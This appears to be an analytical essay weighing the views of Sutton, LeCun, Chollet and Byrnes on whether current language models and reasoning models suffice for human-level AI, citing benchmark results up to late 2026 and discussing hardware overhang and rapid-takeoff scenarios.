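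Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, told Patel in September 2025 that language models begin in the wrong place, even though they use so much computation. A language model learns what a person would say next, which Sutton distinguished from learning what will happen next. It has no goal in the world, and in ordinary use it does not learn from the outcomes of its actions. He wanted systems that keep learning from what happens to them, the approach he and David Silver had called the era of experience. He predicted that such systems would eventually overtake those that depend on human knowledge, as had happened in Go.

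Results since then partly support this view. Rewarding models for the outcomes of their attempts has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming. However, the successful systems first learned from human writing, which Sutton thought was a poor foundation.

Most of their learning also still happens before release. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of May, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). It can take in up to a million tokens at once, so it can use what it tried earlier in a job, but its parameters stay the same. Models can still complete some tasks that take a person a week, which suggests that learning on the job isn't essential to all long work. But METR's tasks are a lenient test of this, because METR chose ones that a newcomer can do from written instructions. Experienced employees rely much more on what they learned in earlier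 jobs.

### LeCun and Chollet on understanding

Yann LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change if someone acts. A machine with a good world model could compare plans before trying any of them. LeCun's design, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, turns each scene into a shorter description and predicts the next description rather than every detail of the next scene. In a video of a street, for example, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a network trained to do so will waste computation.

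LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes in 16,000 waking hours, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. In his view, AI needs both video, which would supply what text leaves out, and a method that can learn from it.

In a 2022 interview he predicted that even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but language models got this right by early 2023. Newer results also count against the broader claim that such models cannot deal with the physical world. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic ran the test itself, in a simulator, which is more forgiving than a real kitchen or building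 site.

LeCun's own approach has had some success too. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. After only 62 hours of recordings from robots, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in rooms it had not seen. This suggests that networks can learn something useful from video, but it doesn't show that language models can't gain the same abilities another way. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that something better would replace the present kind of language model in three to five years, so his prediction cannot fail before 2028.

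In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. By this definition, a program that plays chess well after millions of games may be highly skilled without being very intelligent. Chollet believed that scaling up language models would mainly give them more memorized patterns. He proposed combining neural networks with a search for short programs that solve each new problem.

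His first test was a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with a few examples. For years, the results supported his view. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles. That December, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76%, and 88% with far more computation.

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive games without instructions and measures how efficiently it learns them, which was meant to make the test harder to beat from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. In the same publication, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels.

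MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while older models in OpenAI's chart did not. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the adapter hardly makes the test unfair, because a person also remembers the previous move. The ARC Prize team cautioned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

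The test also falls short of Chollet's definition because it counts the actions an agent takes in a new game but not the experience it brings. Astra's developers could prepare it with more text and practice than a person could get through in many lifetimes. Chollet's prediction that language models could not adapt to new problems was wrong for these games. His claim that they learn inefficiently overall may still be true, but it is unclear whether that matters to an employer who pays for the training only once.

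### Byrnes and an algorithm for existing machines

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain as part of his work on AI safety, revisits an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or less, using "very little compute". He considers this plausible because he thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered and that language models do not use.

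In an earlier post, he guessed that 10^14 FLOP/s would probably be enough to run such an algorithm at human speed. That is the same as Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, and a gaming computer can already reach it.

On Byrnes's view, training would not be an obstacle either. If the algorithm learned as efficiently as a person, 32 years of experience at 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 could do this in under two hours at full speed, provided that the system could take in experience that quickly. The same chips could then run about 160,000 copies. If he is right, today's machines are fast enough to train and run such a system, and only the algorithm is missing. This surplus of computing power is called a hardware overhang, and it grows as AI companies build more data centres.

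Many people find it hard to believe that such a valuable algorithm could remain undiscovered. Thousands of researchers are looking for better methods, and a company that found this one could make enormous profits. When so much money is at stake, people rarely miss an idea for years if they could have found it earlier. There are exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, but luggage inventors faced much less competition. The objection is weaker if finding the algorithm requires knowledge of the brain that most AI companies are not trying to acquire. The algorithm may also exist but need far more than 10^14 FLOP/s, since Carlsmith's plausible range goes up to 10^17.

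Byrnes expected language models to plateau, as he argued in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025). They had not done so by November 2026. A plateau would have been evidence that a different method was needed, but continued progress is only weak evidence about whether a method exists that needs much less compute. People could build human-level AI with language models that use large amounts of compute and only later discover that a gaming computer would have been enough.

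A language model built with present methods might do research well enough to find the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, and both sides would then have been partly right. But in Epoch AI's research test, no model invented a training method as good as the human-designed one it had to match.

### Are reasoning models a new algorithm?

Arguments about "present methods" depend on whether reasoning models count as a present method or a new idea. These models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, learn from rewards for successful attempts at problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen much faster since then. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, while the best models without this training improved by 6.

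Comparing similar models shows how large the initial step was. The last column divides each gain by six points a year, the rate at which the ordinary models improved.

| Ordinary model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Equivalent years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 1.1 |
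| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 0.2 |

The scores have margins of error of several points, so the smallest gain could be chance. DeepSeek's pair of models is the most informative because the company published its methods. R1 started from the same base network as V3, and its extra training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training. R1's gain seems easy to classify as algorithmic progress.

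When o3 solved Chollet's puzzles, he wrote that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the result, and that further progress would depend on new ideas as well as scale.

The case for calling the method an old algorithm is that hardly any of its parts were new. By 1992 researchers had described ways to adjust a network towards rewarded actions, and AlphaGo's training had used one. People had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. The training also works only if the network sometimes succeeds, and the small networks of earlier years would have failed at hard problems almost every time. On this account the method became practical only with enough pretraining compute, much as backpropagation needed faster chips and more photographs. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which the 5% figure doesn't include.

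Most of the recent progress could be credited to a new idea or to more compute, depending on whether reasoning models count as a discovery or as a new use of compute. The best score on the index rose by about 37 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At six points a year, it would have risen by only 13, which suggests that about two-thirds of the gain came from reasoning models. This estimate is rough, because developers had less reason to improve ordinary models once reasoning models did better.

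If reasoning models are a new algorithm, people who said in 2023 that larger language models would not be enough were largely right. Companies already working on language models found the missing idea within two years, and it did not make their chips or networks obsolete. Another idea may be necessary, and nobody can use the supply of chips to predict when it will arrive. If reasoning models are an old algorithm that finally had enough compute, the same record supports Amodei, and the obvious plan is to keep making training runs larger.

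Algorithms seem to account for most of the first jump, and compute and better training tasks for much of the later rise, though outsiders cannot check this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the speed-up from reinforcement learning as a sign that the same amount of research effort had begun to produce more progress.

A slowdown would help show which explanation is right. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so developers could expand it much faster than the budget itself. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as total spending and chip supply allow. If compute has driven most of the gains since o1, progress should then slow unless someone finds another method. Some forecasters expected this slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but it had not happened by November 2026, when Fable 5.2 scored above the trend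 Epoch AI had drawn from earlier reasoning models.
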